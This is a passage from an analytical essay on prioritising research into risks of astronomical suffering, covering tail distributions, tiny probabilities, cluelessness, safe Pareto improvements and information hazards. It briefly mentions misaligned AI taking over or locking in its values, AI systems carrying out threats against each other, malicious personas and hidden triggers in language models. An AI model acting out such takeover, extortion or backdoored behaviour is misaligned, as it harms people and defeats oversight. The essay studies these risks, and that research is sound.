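DiGiovanni's general argument for working on the worst plausible outcomes has two assumptions. The first is that a fairly small set of factors, which people today can influence, accounts for much of expected future suffering. The second, which DiGiovanni credits to Lukas Gloor, is that making the worst futures only as bad as the median future would avert many times more suffering than removing all suffering from the median future. The median future is the middle one when all possible futures are ranked by how much suffering they contain.

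Suppose that 99% of futures contain 1 unit of suffering and the other 1% contain 10,000. Abolishing suffering in all the ordinary futures would avert 0.99 units in expectation. Making all the terrible futures ordinary would avert 0.01 × 9,999, or about 100 units. A project with a 1% chance of achieving the second would therefore be slightly better than one certain to achieve the first.

DiGiovanni gives two reasons to think the real future resembles this example. First, if no s-risk occurs, people may eliminate most severe suffering anyway. Human health and life satisfaction have improved, people have extended moral concern to more kinds of beings, and cultivated meat might end the demand for farmed animals. Second, suffering today is small compared with what could exist, since no known civilisation has filled other star systems with sentient minds.

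The first reason is more convincing for humans than for animals. Farmers have kept more and more animals over the same decades that human health improved, and DiGiovanni is unsure whether future agents would help wild animals unless people start advocating for it soon. The second reason concerns only how bad the worst futures could be. If the terrible futures in the example had a one-in-a-million chance instead of a 1% chance, turning them all into ordinary futures would avert only 0.01 units, about a hundredth of what abolishing ordinary suffering would achieve. DiGiovanni accepts that anyone who rejects the comparison should pay more attention to present suffering, for which there is more direct evidence.

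DiGiovanni uses mental health as an analogy for the assumption that a few factors dominate. If most mental illnesses had one root cause, a reformer could tackle that cause; otherwise, they would have to choose among treatments for many separate illnesses. S-risks might be similar. Even if a few factors dominate, researchers could pick the wrong ones, particularly if much of the risk is still unknown.

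### How heavy the tail is

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few extreme cases make up most of the total. Baumann suggests several ways to test whether future suffering is distributed like this. One is to ask whether the worst 1% of futures account for more than half of expected suffering. Another uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality, with a suggested threshold of 0.75. The coefficient would be 0 if every future contained the same amount of suffering and close to 1 if a few contained nearly all of it. For comparison, estimates for global income range from 0.61 to 0.68.

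He thinks it plausible to model the amount of future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how well powerful groups cooperate and what they value. Such a product approximately follows a lognormal distribution, whose spread depends on a parameter σ (sigma). The distribution's Gini coefficient is erf(σ/2), where erf is a standard function in statistics. The table shows the effect of changing σ.

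| σ | How much worse the 99th percentile is than the median | Gini coefficient | Share of expected suffering in the worst 1% of futures | Share in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 0.52 | 9% | 39% |
| 2 | 105 times | 0.84 | 37% | 76% |
| 3 | 1,070 times | 0.97 | 75% | 96% |

With a σ of 2, the distribution passes the Gini test but fails the other, so two people could agree on all the numbers and still disagree about whether extreme outcomes dominate. Nobody knows the real σ. Nine independent factors, each with a σ of 0.7, would give a combined σ of 0.7 × √9 = 2.1, and the worst 1% of futures would contain about 41% of expected suffering. But if the factors tended to go wrong together, with a correlation of only 0.125 between the logarithms of any two, the combined σ would be about 3 and the share would be 74%. Research on whether risk factors occur together could affect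 the argument for worst-case work as much as research on how bad each factor is.

Baumann looks for guidance in other kinds of harm. War deaths and damage from natural disasters both have heavy tails. *The Long Tail of Disaster* reports that among roughly the hundred costliest disasters, cost falls by about half each time the rank doubles. If that held exactly for the top 100, the worst disaster would account for about a fifth of their total cost, and the top ten for more than half. It is less obvious that the worst crimes do most of the harm caused by crime, and police forces spend a lot on murder without ignoring theft. It is also unclear whether most of today's suffering comes from one source. Baumann doubts the common claim that factory farming is by far the largest source once industrial fishing, insect farming and accidental harm to animals are included.

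He concludes that a significant fraction of resources should go to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. The comparisons can't establish much more than that, because wars and disasters recur, while s-risks have never happened. Even where data exist, heavy tails make past averages unreliable, and *Fat-Tailed Distributions* gives examples from flood insurance and crop losses. An average taken before the largest event will usually be too low.

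In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Magnus Vinding argues that even a very heavy tail wouldn't justify focusing on a few scenarios. In 2007, the richest 1% of Americans owned 35% of the country's wealth, but that 1% was about three million people, who had made their money in many different ways. Word use is even more unequal. In a standard collection of American English texts, 135 words, 0.27% of the distinct words, make up half of the text. If s-risks followed the same pattern, there would be 135 major risks, or almost five for each of the 28 people at the two main organisations to study.

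Vinding thinks a heavy tail has clearer implications for the mildest risks. The poorest 60% of Americans owned less than 5% of the wealth, so a tax collector with very few staff could mostly ignore them. In the same way, researchers could drop the scenarios with the least expected suffering without knowing which one is worst.

The distribution of humanity's possible impact on s-risks may also have a second tail, because human civilisation might prevent s-risks that alien civilisations would otherwise cause (Vinding and Baumann, 2021, *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed*). Human expansion into space could then reduce suffering as well as increase it, so it is hard to rank measures that make expansion more or less likely. Vinding and Baumann tentatively conclude that the safest aim, on many moral views, is to improve the quality of humanity's future.

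### Tiny probabilities

Suppose somebody argues that risk C could be a thousand times as severe as the table assumes. A unit of work on C would then avert 1 unit of harm, a hundred times as much as a unit of work on B, even though it would lower the chance of C by only one in 100 million. Because we have hardly any evidence of how bad an imagined future could be, anyone can move a scenario to the top of the ranking by describing a larger disaster.

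Philosophers discuss this problem as "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks for $100 and promises to pay back an infinite amount tomorrow. The promise is almost certainly false, but if it has any chance of being true, the expected gain from paying is infinite. One response is to treat extremely small probabilities as zero. DiGiovanni cites philosophers who think it irrational to prefer an arbitrarily small reduction in the chance of a huge harm to a large reduction in the chance of a moderate one.

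But any probability cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and the result depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Someone who ignores anything less likely than one in a million would dismiss 10,000 mutually exclusive scenarios that each have a one in ten million chance, even though the chance that one of them happens is one in a thousand. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* therefore judges s-risks as a category, and argues that new technology and larger populations could greatly increase familiar kinds of mass suffering.

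This is a reasonable answer to someone who dismisses the whole subject, but it doesn't settle how much one person's work is worth. If 28 researchers working for 50 years lowered the chance of an s-risk from 0.1% to 0.09%, each year of one person's work would lower it by about one in 14 million on average. Someone who ignores changes in probability smaller than one in a million would count the field's combined effort, and even one person's 50 years of work, but not any single year of it. Voters in large elections face the same puzzle, and many of them think it makes sense to consider what the group achieves.

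Analysts can also correct for errors in their estimates. Suppose 20 risks are equally important, but each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The top-ranked risk will then typically look about 70 times as important as it is, because it has the largest overestimate. To compensate, analysts can move each estimate towards a typical value, and move it further if the evidence is weak. For example, suppose the true importance of risks typically varies by a factor of ten, and a new estimate puts one risk at 10,000 times the typical level. If such estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, the best guess falls to 100 times the typical level. If they are typically wrong by a factor of 1,000, it falls to 2.5 times the typical level. These figures assume lognormal distributions. If true importance has an even heavier tail, the correction should be smaller.

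A simpler precaution is to cap the share of the budget that depends on very small probabilities. Funders can also rank twice, with and without the most speculative scenarios, and give some priority to work that does well both times. Baumann, crediting Vinding, notes that people can believe the worst outcomes account for most expected suffering and still refuse to bet on one particular scenario, because the worst outcome may be one nobody has described.

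### Targeted and broad approaches

A targeted project tries to block one pathway to an s-risk, for example by designing AI systems that are less likely to carry out threats against each other. A broad project tries to improve conditions that affect many pathways, such as political stability or concern for suffering. DiGiovanni describes the two as ends of a spectrum. Targeted work involves fewer variables, so its side effects are usually easier to foresee. Broad work depends less on a detailed model of one pathway. Such a model might leave out something crucial and make a targeted project look more effective than it is.

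The choice between a targeted and a broad project depends on how far researchers trust their model of the pathway. Suppose a targeted project averts 2 units of harm if the model is right and nothing if it is wrong, while a broad project averts 0.5 units in either case. The targeted project is better if the model has more than a 25% chance of being right. If the targeted project would add 0.5 units of harm when the model is wrong, that threshold rises to 40%. The chance that a model of a long pathway is right can easily fall below either threshold, because every step has to be right, as with the evolving mining machines.

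Vinding favours giving considerable weight to broad work, because it can reduce many risks at once and take the easiest opportunities in each. He compares a narrow strategy to picking one ticket out of a hundred, hoping it is the longest. People who know little about the tickets will probably pick the wrong one, and they may also be too confident in their choice. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *About us* describes a study in which participants said the less plausible of two hypotheses deserved some weight, but tended to ignore it when making predictions.

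Broad projects can also look better than they are. A project that removed 0.1% of each of the three invented risks would avert 0.0111 units of harm, more than work on B. But 90% of that benefit would come from C, and targeted work removes only 0.01% of C. If the broad project also removed only 0.01% of C, it would avert 0.0021 units in total, about a fifth as much as work on B. Anyone who claims that better politics would reduce every s-risk should explain why it would reduce the most severe ones, in which the normal political system may no longer exist.

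History could provide some evidence. An older list of topics from the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Open Research Questions*, includes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's questions about how often past successes came from preparing for a specific distant challenge and how often they came from improving humanity's general ability to cope. He also asks how often people tried each approach, which we would need to know to interpret the number of successes.

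### From risks to research questions

A ranking of risks can show which research to do first, because some uncertain numbers affect the order and others don't. If a study found that C was twice as severe as assumed in the table, work on C would avert 0.002 units and C would still come last. A researcher would do better to ask how likely B is or how hard C is to reduce.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the probability of B is really 0.1%, and that otherwise it is slightly above 1%, so the average is still 1%. If the lower figure is right, switching from B to A would avert an extra 0.004 units for each later unit of work. For C, suppose there is a 1% chance that a unit of work removes 1% of the risk and a 99% chance that it removes nothing. If the optimistic figure is right, switching from B to C would avert an extra 0.09 units. The researcher must also consider whether an answer will come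 before people make the important decisions, and whether somebody else would find it by then.

| | How likely is B? | How hard is C to reduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer changes the order | 20% | 1% |
| Extra harm averted by switching | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| Chance of an answer in time | 90% | 50% |
| Chance that nobody else would find it in time | 20% | 90% |
| Expected benefit of asking | 0.00014 | 0.00041 |

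The first two rows give the questions almost the same value. The question about C comes out nearly three times as valuable because other people would probably answer the one about B.

Baumann ends his typology with four open questions. He asks which types of s-risk involve the most expected suffering, which are tractable or neglected, what the most important risk factors are, and which interventions work best against each type, including whether any intervention works against several types.

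The first question may never have a precise answer, and in the invented example, the risk with the most expected suffering was the worst one to work on. A rough answer could still help, for instance if it showed that natural s-risks involve a thousand times less expected suffering than agential ones. Tractability is more likely to change the ranking, and researchers can partly test it soon by trying a project for a year and seeing how much progress they make. Neglect is even easier to estimate, mostly by counting who works on what.

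Political scientists and psychologists already study dictatorship, hatred and cruelty, so s-risk researchers can leave much of the work on risk factors to them. They can then concentrate on how these factors are connected to astronomical suffering, which hardly anyone else will investigate. The question about interventions affects spending most directly. If an intervention works against several types of s-risk, a funder could support it without first finding out which type is worst.

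### What the two main organisations have chosen

The Center for Reducing Suffering divides its research agenda into suffering-focused ethics, "macrostrategy" (the overall situation in which people try to influence the long-term future), and interventions. It asks how heavy-tailed future suffering is, what share of it comes from "unknown unknowns", and how people could reduce suffering from unknown sources. It doesn't rank its questions, but says that deciding which ones can wait is an ongoing task. The question about the tail would rank highly if anyone could answer it, because the answer affects how much effort should go to worst cases. Nobody has the data to estimate σ directly, so smaller questions, such as whether two particular risk factors tend to occur together, may be a better place to start.

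The Center on Long-Term Risk has chosen more narrowly, with two agendas covering most of its current work, according to its *Research* page. One is about malicious traits in language models, including spite, sadism and punitiveness. The other is about "safe Pareto improvements", which DiGiovanni defines in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* as changes to agents' bargaining strategies that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. One example is surrogate goals, which divert threats towards something harmless. DiGiovanni considers the approach unusually robust because neither side has to give up bargaining power or agree on what is fair. However, DiGiovanni warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them might make commitments that rule it out.

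The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists eight research fellows, of whom six are working on model personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on s-risk macrostrategy. The balance might be different if the only consideration were who else would do the work, since AI companies and many other research groups already study how models acquire bad dispositions, and far fewer people study safe Pareto improvements. However, personas are easier to study with experiments, and fellows have their own skills and interests. The center also planned in 2025 to build a reputation in one area of research, so it had reasons for the choice besides what the research might find.

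The center once scored research topics out of 10 in *Open Research Questions*. Comparing the suffering that would result from AI under human control with the suffering from uncontrolled AI got 10. Suffering-focused ethics got 8, scenarios for how advanced AI might arrive got 6, and anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions about the universe from the fact that we exist at a particular time and place, got 4. The list also covered which questions people could "hand off" to future generations. The center now labels both this list and a 2020 list of priority areas out of date.

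Effective Thesis still described the field as being in its early stages in 2023 (*Preventing S-risks*), so it is reasonable for priorities to change. But a single score out of ten doesn't show whether a topic ranks low because it is unimportant, too difficult, or already being worked on by others. If the organisations published separate estimates for each of these factors, outsiders could see which estimate had changed when a topic moved up or down, and could challenge it if they had better evidence.

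## Deciding whether to act on a finding and whether to publish it

Acting on a correct finding can still backfire, meaning that it increases the harm it was meant to reduce. This is a serious worry with s-risks because people may not notice a mistake until it is too late to correct. Publishing a finding can also backfire if somebody uses it to cause harm.

### How alignment work could backfire

AI alignment is work on making AI systems do what their designers intend. DiGiovanni argues that it could either reduce or increase s-risks. It could reduce them because an uncontrolled system might run vast numbers of suffering simulations or start a destructive conflict. But better alignment could also make things worse in three ways. A system with ordinary human values might be more likely than an indifferent one to fill space with living beings, many of whom might be miserable. A cruel ruler could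 use a well-controlled system to hurt people. And partial progress could turn a complete failure into a near miss that causes more suffering. DiGiovanni concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks.

Suppose an alignment project lowers the chance of an uncontrolled AI by 2 percentage points, raising the chance that ordinary people control the AI by 1.9 points and the chance that a sadist does by 0.1. Suppose also that expected suffering is 1 unit under an uncontrolled AI and 0.5 units under ordinary people. Putting ordinary people in control then prevents 0.0095 units. But the project does more harm than good if the sadist would cause more than 10.5 times as much suffering as the uncontrolled AI, and nobody has evidence on whether the true multiple is 5 or 50.

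Other popular ideas have similar problems. Persuading people to care about artificial minds might also lead them to create more of those minds, some with miserable lives. Lobbying against space settlement might provoke others to lobby for it, and both sides would waste their money.

### Cluelessness

Cluelessness means being unable to say whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished a simple form from a complex one. In the simple form, helping a stranger across the road may delay a driver and so change which children are born over the following centuries. You could cause a tyrant to be born or prevent a tyrant's birth, and you have no reason to expect one result more than the other. Greaves thought people could reasonably ignore effects like these.

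In complex cases, there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A charity that prevents malaria saves children's lives, but it may also change population size, which could affect the economy, the climate and the number of farmed animals in conflicting ways. Alignment work is also a complex case, because there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad side effects.

### Unawareness

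Greaves's cases involve effects that people can describe but can't weigh. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adds effects that people haven't thought of. Unawareness also covers possibilities people have imagined only in outline. For example, "a misaligned AI takes over" could mean that the AI fills the universe with paperclips or leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe.

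DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the sceptical argument as three premises:

1. To justify preferring action A to action B on impartial grounds, people need some reason to expect that idealised versions of themselves, able to add up every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no basis for expecting A's value to be higher than B's, lower or equal.
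3. For any two actions, people's understanding of the consequences across the universe is that coarse.

If all three are true, nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other, whether that action is giving money to a hospital or designing safer AI. People would still have reasons to act that don't depend on an action's total consequences, such as honesty and compassion.

Suppose the defensible estimates of a project's effect run from −2 to +3 units of harm averted, with 0 for doing nothing. Someone who considered every value in that range equally likely would expect +0.5 and go ahead. DiGiovanni would object that the evidence gives no reason to weight the values equally, or in any other particular way. On DiGiovanni's rule, one action is better than another only if it is better under every defensible estimate, so the project is neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

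It isn't exactly as good as doing nothing either. If it were, an extra benefit of 0.5 units would make it better than doing nothing. But that only moves the range to −1.5 to +3.5, which still includes losses. The extra benefit would have to be more than 2 units to make it better across the whole range.

Two projects can be comparable even when their ranges of estimates overlap. Suppose the first project's estimates run from −2 to +3, and a second project would do 1 unit worse under every set of assumptions, so its estimates run from −3 to +2. The first project is then clearly better than the second, even though nobody can tell whether either is better than doing nothing.

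The third premise is the easiest to dispute. DiGiovanni defends it by pointing out that effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of a project, so they are probably missing others. The considerations they know about may also be a biased sample, because people who want to act tend to notice reasons for acting and cautious people tend to notice dangers.

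DiGiovanni illustrates the premise with research on controlling AI systems, supposing that it could lower the chance that a rogue AI locks in its values by as much as 2 points or raise it by as much as 1. The chance could rise if, for example, better controls made companies complacent. DiGiovanni admits that the numbers are made up, and argues that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. But a critic who thinks complacency is a minor effect could propose a range that includes only falls, and made-up numbers can't rule that range out. Greaves herself, writing with MacAskill, doubted that any plausible degree of imprecision would undermine the case for trying to improve the long-term future.

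### What this means for research

Writers on s-risks argue for research partly because so much may be undiscovered. The sceptical argument is that the same ignorance prevents anyone from judging the effects of research. A study might give a cruel person an idea, divert money from a project that would have worked, or lead a funder to support something that backfires.

In the earlier example of a funder choosing between two interventions, a free study that was right 75% of the time was worth 0.9 units. If defensible estimates of the study's unforeseen effects range from −2 to +3, its total value could be anywhere from −1.1 to +3.9, so the funder can't tell whether it is worth doing. If they range only from −0.2 to +0.3, its total value is between 0.7 and 1.2, and the funder should go ahead.

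A small private study seems more likely to have the narrower range, because fewer people will read it and change what they do. A sceptic could reply that one of those few readers might later design an important AI system. The sceptic would also question the 0.9, since the funder calculated it from precise probabilities that nobody has for s-risks. Still, DiGiovanni accepts that someone might agree with the first two premises but think the third does not apply to a few cautious projects, such as saving resources until the situation is clearer. That person should choose those projects, which might include private research, over riskier ones.

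### Replies to the sceptic

Greaves and MacAskill suggest trying to influence which lasting state the world enters. If a lock-in is near, people only have to judge which state would be better and how to make it more likely, rather than predict the next million years. DiGiovanni makes this argument but warns that it may be hard to tell which states are more prone to s-risks. The approach works best when two states differ in an obvious and relevant way, such as permanent rule by a sadist and no permanent ruler. It works much less well for a choice between "humans settle space" and "an AI settles space", because each includes both terrible and harmless futures.

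Another reply is to build the capacity of successors, who will know more about the dangers, and leave the decision to them. But even with better information, they may not want what today's researchers want. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs and urged him to support research. In July 1945, Szilard petitioned against using the bomb before Japan had been offered detailed surrender terms. The officials in charge knew far more than he had in 1939, and they made a choice he opposed. DiGiovanni suggests promoting norms against actions that risk immense suffering, which might guide successors whatever else they want.

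Researchers can also look for projects that do well under many different models of the future. If nine models each have an independent 30% chance of being wrong about whether a project helps or harms, the chance that most of them are wrong is only about 10%. But if they all depend on one assumption, the chance that they are all wrong could be as high as 30%. Testing a project on models by people who disagree about AI, politics and human nature is therefore more informative than testing it on many variations of one model. It still can't reveal a danger that all of those people have overlooked.

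The simplest reply is that unknown effects cancel out in expectation. If nobody knows whether they are good or bad, people can ignore them and decide based on what they do know. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new effect changes what people should expect of the effects still undiscovered, so they can no longer assume that these cancel out. For example, if campaigners for the welfare of artificial minds realise that their work could help a hostile AI win public sympathy, they might reasonably suspect that it has other bad effects too.

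This answer is weaker than it looks, because an estimate can be zero today even if tomorrow's discovery will move it up or down, just as a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads until someone sees the result. DiGiovanni argues more convincingly that zero is an arbitrary choice. If the reasons on each side are vague, there is no more basis for zero than for −0.3 or +0.4. The underlying disagreement is about whether it is rational to act on a best guess when other guesses would be just as defensible.

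Critics of the argument defend best guesses. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues that examples of hard questions don't establish the far stronger claim that nobody could form a reasonable judgement about them, however carefully they investigated. *The Train to Arbitraryland* points out that it is unclear where understanding becomes too coarse to justify a best guess. People choose careers and governments choose energy policies without foreseeing everything that will follow. DiGiovanni places the limit where the decision depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and thinks impartial altruism is well past it.

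Another objection is that people who treat options as incomparable can lose money on a series of trades. Suppose a foundation considers alignment work and political reform incomparable. It closes an alignment programme to start a political one, and later switches back, paying $100,000 each time. Neither switch seemed wrong when the foundation made it, but it ends up with its original programme and $200,000 less. DiGiovanni replies that this objection assumes people should make each choice without regard to their earlier ones, but a foundation that remembers its first switch can refuse the second.

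None of these replies fully refutes the sceptical argument, but the third premise seems too sweeping. People have much better grounds for judging a small, reversible project than a large, irreversible one, partly because they can stop the small project if they learn it is doing harm. A best guess that a project will do good may be enough reason to fund a pilot study, but it is a poor reason to permanently change how powerful AI systems behave.

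What a person should do also depends on which premise they reject. Someone who rejects the first because they think they need to consider only the effects they can judge should arguably help people and animals alive today. Someone who rejects the second should make a best guess about all the effects, including the strange ones.

### Strategic readiness

The Center on Long-Term Risk calls its work on these problems "strategic readiness", which means understanding when and how interventions robustly reduce s-risks. Its methods include scenario planning and "nearcasting" (asking how events would unfold if powerful AI arrived in a world much like today's). It also models the effects of interventions to find the conditions in which to use them.

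A memo by DiGiovanni, in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, explains what the center looks for. An intervention is robust to the extent that the argument for it doesn't depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, especially undiscovered ways in which it could backfire. The memo, which credits Anni Leskelä with the framework, separates two requirements:

- Outcome robustness means that changing the target in the intended direction would be good overall.
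- Implementation robustness means that the intervention would actually change the target in that direction, without side effects that might outweigh the benefit.

Suppose an intervention targets the chance that humans keep control of AI. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear whether human settlement of space would be better than settlement by a misaligned AI, so outcome robustness is in doubt. Even if human control is better, safety work might make it less likely by making AI companies complacent. Or the work might succeed but increase the risk of extinction from another cause, such as a war between great powers with new weapons. Researchers can easily check one of these points and forget the others.

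If the sceptical argument is right, no intervention can be fully robust. But the memo treats robustness as a matter of degree, so the center can compare how robust projects are without first settling whether the argument is right.

The Center on Long-Term Risk planned to spend part of 2026 identifying the conditions in which its work on personas and on safe Pareto improvements would be safe to use. It also planned to analyse how each could backfire, and to watch for developments that would signal it was time to intervene. Its review of 2025 doesn't list conditions for acting, but an invented example is that the center won't recommend a training method against malicious personas until two independent groups have found no hidden triggers in models trained with it. An organisation that writes down such a condition in advance will find it harder to lower its standards when an opportunity appears.

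### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement can leave every party better off. Suppose two AI systems are dividing 100 units of resources. They usually reach a deal, but 10% of the time neither backs down, and they fight until only 20 units remain. On average, 92 units survive. Now suppose they agree in advance to replace any fight with a less destructive contest that gives each side the same chance of winning as the fight would and leaves 60 units. If they bargain as before, the average rises to 96, and each side can expect to gain.

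The improvement depends on both sides bargaining as if a real fight were still possible. If the less damaging contest made them more stubborn and they clashed 30% of the time, the average would fall to 88, and both would be worse off than before. Someone who cares mainly about suffering might still prefer this result if the contest hurts nobody.

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. Designers might build a system that treats destroying a worthless digital token as seriously as torturing a simulated person. An extortionist could then threaten the token with the same chance of success, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. But the system would have to give in to both kinds of threat equally readily. Extortionists would go back to threatening people if the system cared less about the token, and they would have a new reason to threaten the token if it cared more.

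The approach does well on outcome robustness, because fewer destructive conflicts would be good in most futures. However, "every party" includes only the parties to the bargain. If two regimes torture their prisoners, an agreement that prevents a ruinous war between them could leave both free to torture more people for longer. The prisoners would have no say in the agreement, and neither would animals or artificial minds.

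Implementation is harder. DiGiovanni warns of commitments that rule such an arrangement out and of moves that would remove other parties' incentive to agree to it. For example, if a system promised to use a surrogate goal whatever its rivals did, they would have less reason to offer anything in return. The Center on Long-Term Risk has studied when attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements could undermine them. It has also begun drafting policies to propose to AI companies, and plans to get comments from other researchers and company contacts before turning the drafts into detailed requests.

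### Information hazards

Publishing a finding is also an intervention, and people can rarely undo it. In a 2011 paper, Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be detailed, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or only a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Drawing attention to information that is already public can also make it more dangerous. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his side became aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

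A particular problem with publishing s-risk research is that it could help someone make threats. To make an effective threat, an extortionist has to know what the target most wants to prevent, find a way to cause it, and convince the target that the danger is real. A detailed paper about an extreme harm could help with all three, especially if its author says preventing that harm matters more than anything else.

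The danger of such a paper depends partly on whether hostile people would have had the idea anyway. Suppose a cruel regime will one day have the technology to torture simulated minds, and will use a particular method if it knows of the method and nobody blocks it. A researcher who has thought of the method can keep quiet, tell a few people who could develop a defence, or publish. Defenders have a 5% chance of blocking the method if the researcher keeps quiet, 30% if they are told privately, and 40% after publication, when more people can help. A private warning has a 10% chance of leaking to the regime.

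| What the researcher does | Chance of harm if the method is obvious | Chance of harm if the method is ingenious |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 90% | 28.5% |
| Tells a few defenders | 67% | 26% |
| Publishes | 60% | 60% |

Here, the regime has a 95% chance of thinking of the obvious method unaided and a 30% chance of thinking of the ingenious one. Publishing is the best option for the obvious method and the worst for the ingenious one. Telling a few defenders about the ingenious method is slightly better than telling no one only if the chance of a leak is below about 15%.

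These figures are discouraging for the search for unknown s-risks. If many people have looked for s-risks and nobody has described a particular scenario, that scenario is less likely to be obvious, so publishing it is more dangerous than repeating a familiar one. But many s-risks don't depend on anyone wanting to cause harm. A company that read about the danger of accidentally creating software that suffers would have no reason to exploit the description, and might prevent the suffering. Researchers can therefore be much more open about incidental s-risks than agential ones.

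### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes it harder to find mistakes. Suppose a paper overlooks a consideration that would reverse its conclusion, and each reader has an independent 10% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one reader notices is 27% with three colleagues and 96% with 30 readers. The real chance for the colleagues is probably lower, because people who work together share assumptions. If unawareness is as serious a problem as DiGiovanni thinks, s-risk researchers need outside criticism more than most researchers do.

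People also repeat work that others have kept secret. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, developed the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, but the agency kept them secret until 1997. Meanwhile, academics in the United States reinvented and published them. S-risk research has a smaller example. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at the center in 2016, and Baumann first published the idea in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, independently considered something similar. Nothing suggests that the center was hiding the idea, and people often have the same idea even when they publish promptly.

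Much of the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on strategic readiness remains unpublished. The center says that this research mainly supported its work on personas and safe Pareto improvements, but doesn't explain why it hasn't released more. It may consider some of the work hazardous, or may not have had time to write it up. Either way, outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the center's decisions about when an intervention is safe, and donors have to rely partly on trust. The center could reduce this problem by publishing its general criteria, as it did with the memo on robustness, and by letting a few independent reviewers read the rest.

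Experts can also disagree about what is safe to publish. In 2011, an American advisory board recommended that two journals leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. A few months later, after reading revised versions of the papers, the board voted unanimously to support publishing one and 12 to 6 to support publishing the other.

When several people hold the same dangerous information, the least cautious of them can make it public. If ten researchers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe to publish, there is a 65% chance that at least one will do so. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the "unilateralist's curse". Researchers can reduce it by agreeing to follow the group's judgement, although a group that shares a bias towards secrecy could then suppress something useful.

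### A short decision procedure

Someone with a new finding could work through these steps:

1. Write down what the project is supposed to change, how it could have the opposite effect, and what else it might affect. Ask people outside the project to add to the list.
2. Estimate the project's effect under several different sets of assumptions. If it does better than the alternatives under all of them, go ahead.
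3. If the estimates include serious losses, look for a smaller or reversible version. Otherwise, state in advance what evidence would make the project safe enough.
4. If there is no safer version and the evidence isn't available, hold back and support work whose benefits don't depend on the distant future.
5. Before publishing, ask whether hostile people would probably have the idea anyway and whether defenders need it. Publish obvious dangers and general safeguards, and leave out details that would mainly help an attacker.
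6. If the finding seems both ingenious and dangerous, show it to a few trusted people with different views before deciding, and don't publish against the judgement of most of them.

In the earlier example of evolving mining machines, a researcher might campaign for a law requiring strong error correction, because it would stop the machines from evolving the capacity to suffer. But reliable copying could also help the machines spread, and the law might make people more willing to build them. If the original design could already suffer, error correction would preserve that capacity in every copy.

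It might be better to propose limiting the number of copies and using error correction so that no mutation removes the limit. The researcher could start by asking engineers to test both measures in a simulation too simple to suffer. Publishing the scenario would carry little risk, because the basic worry is already familiar and an extortionist could do very little with the description.
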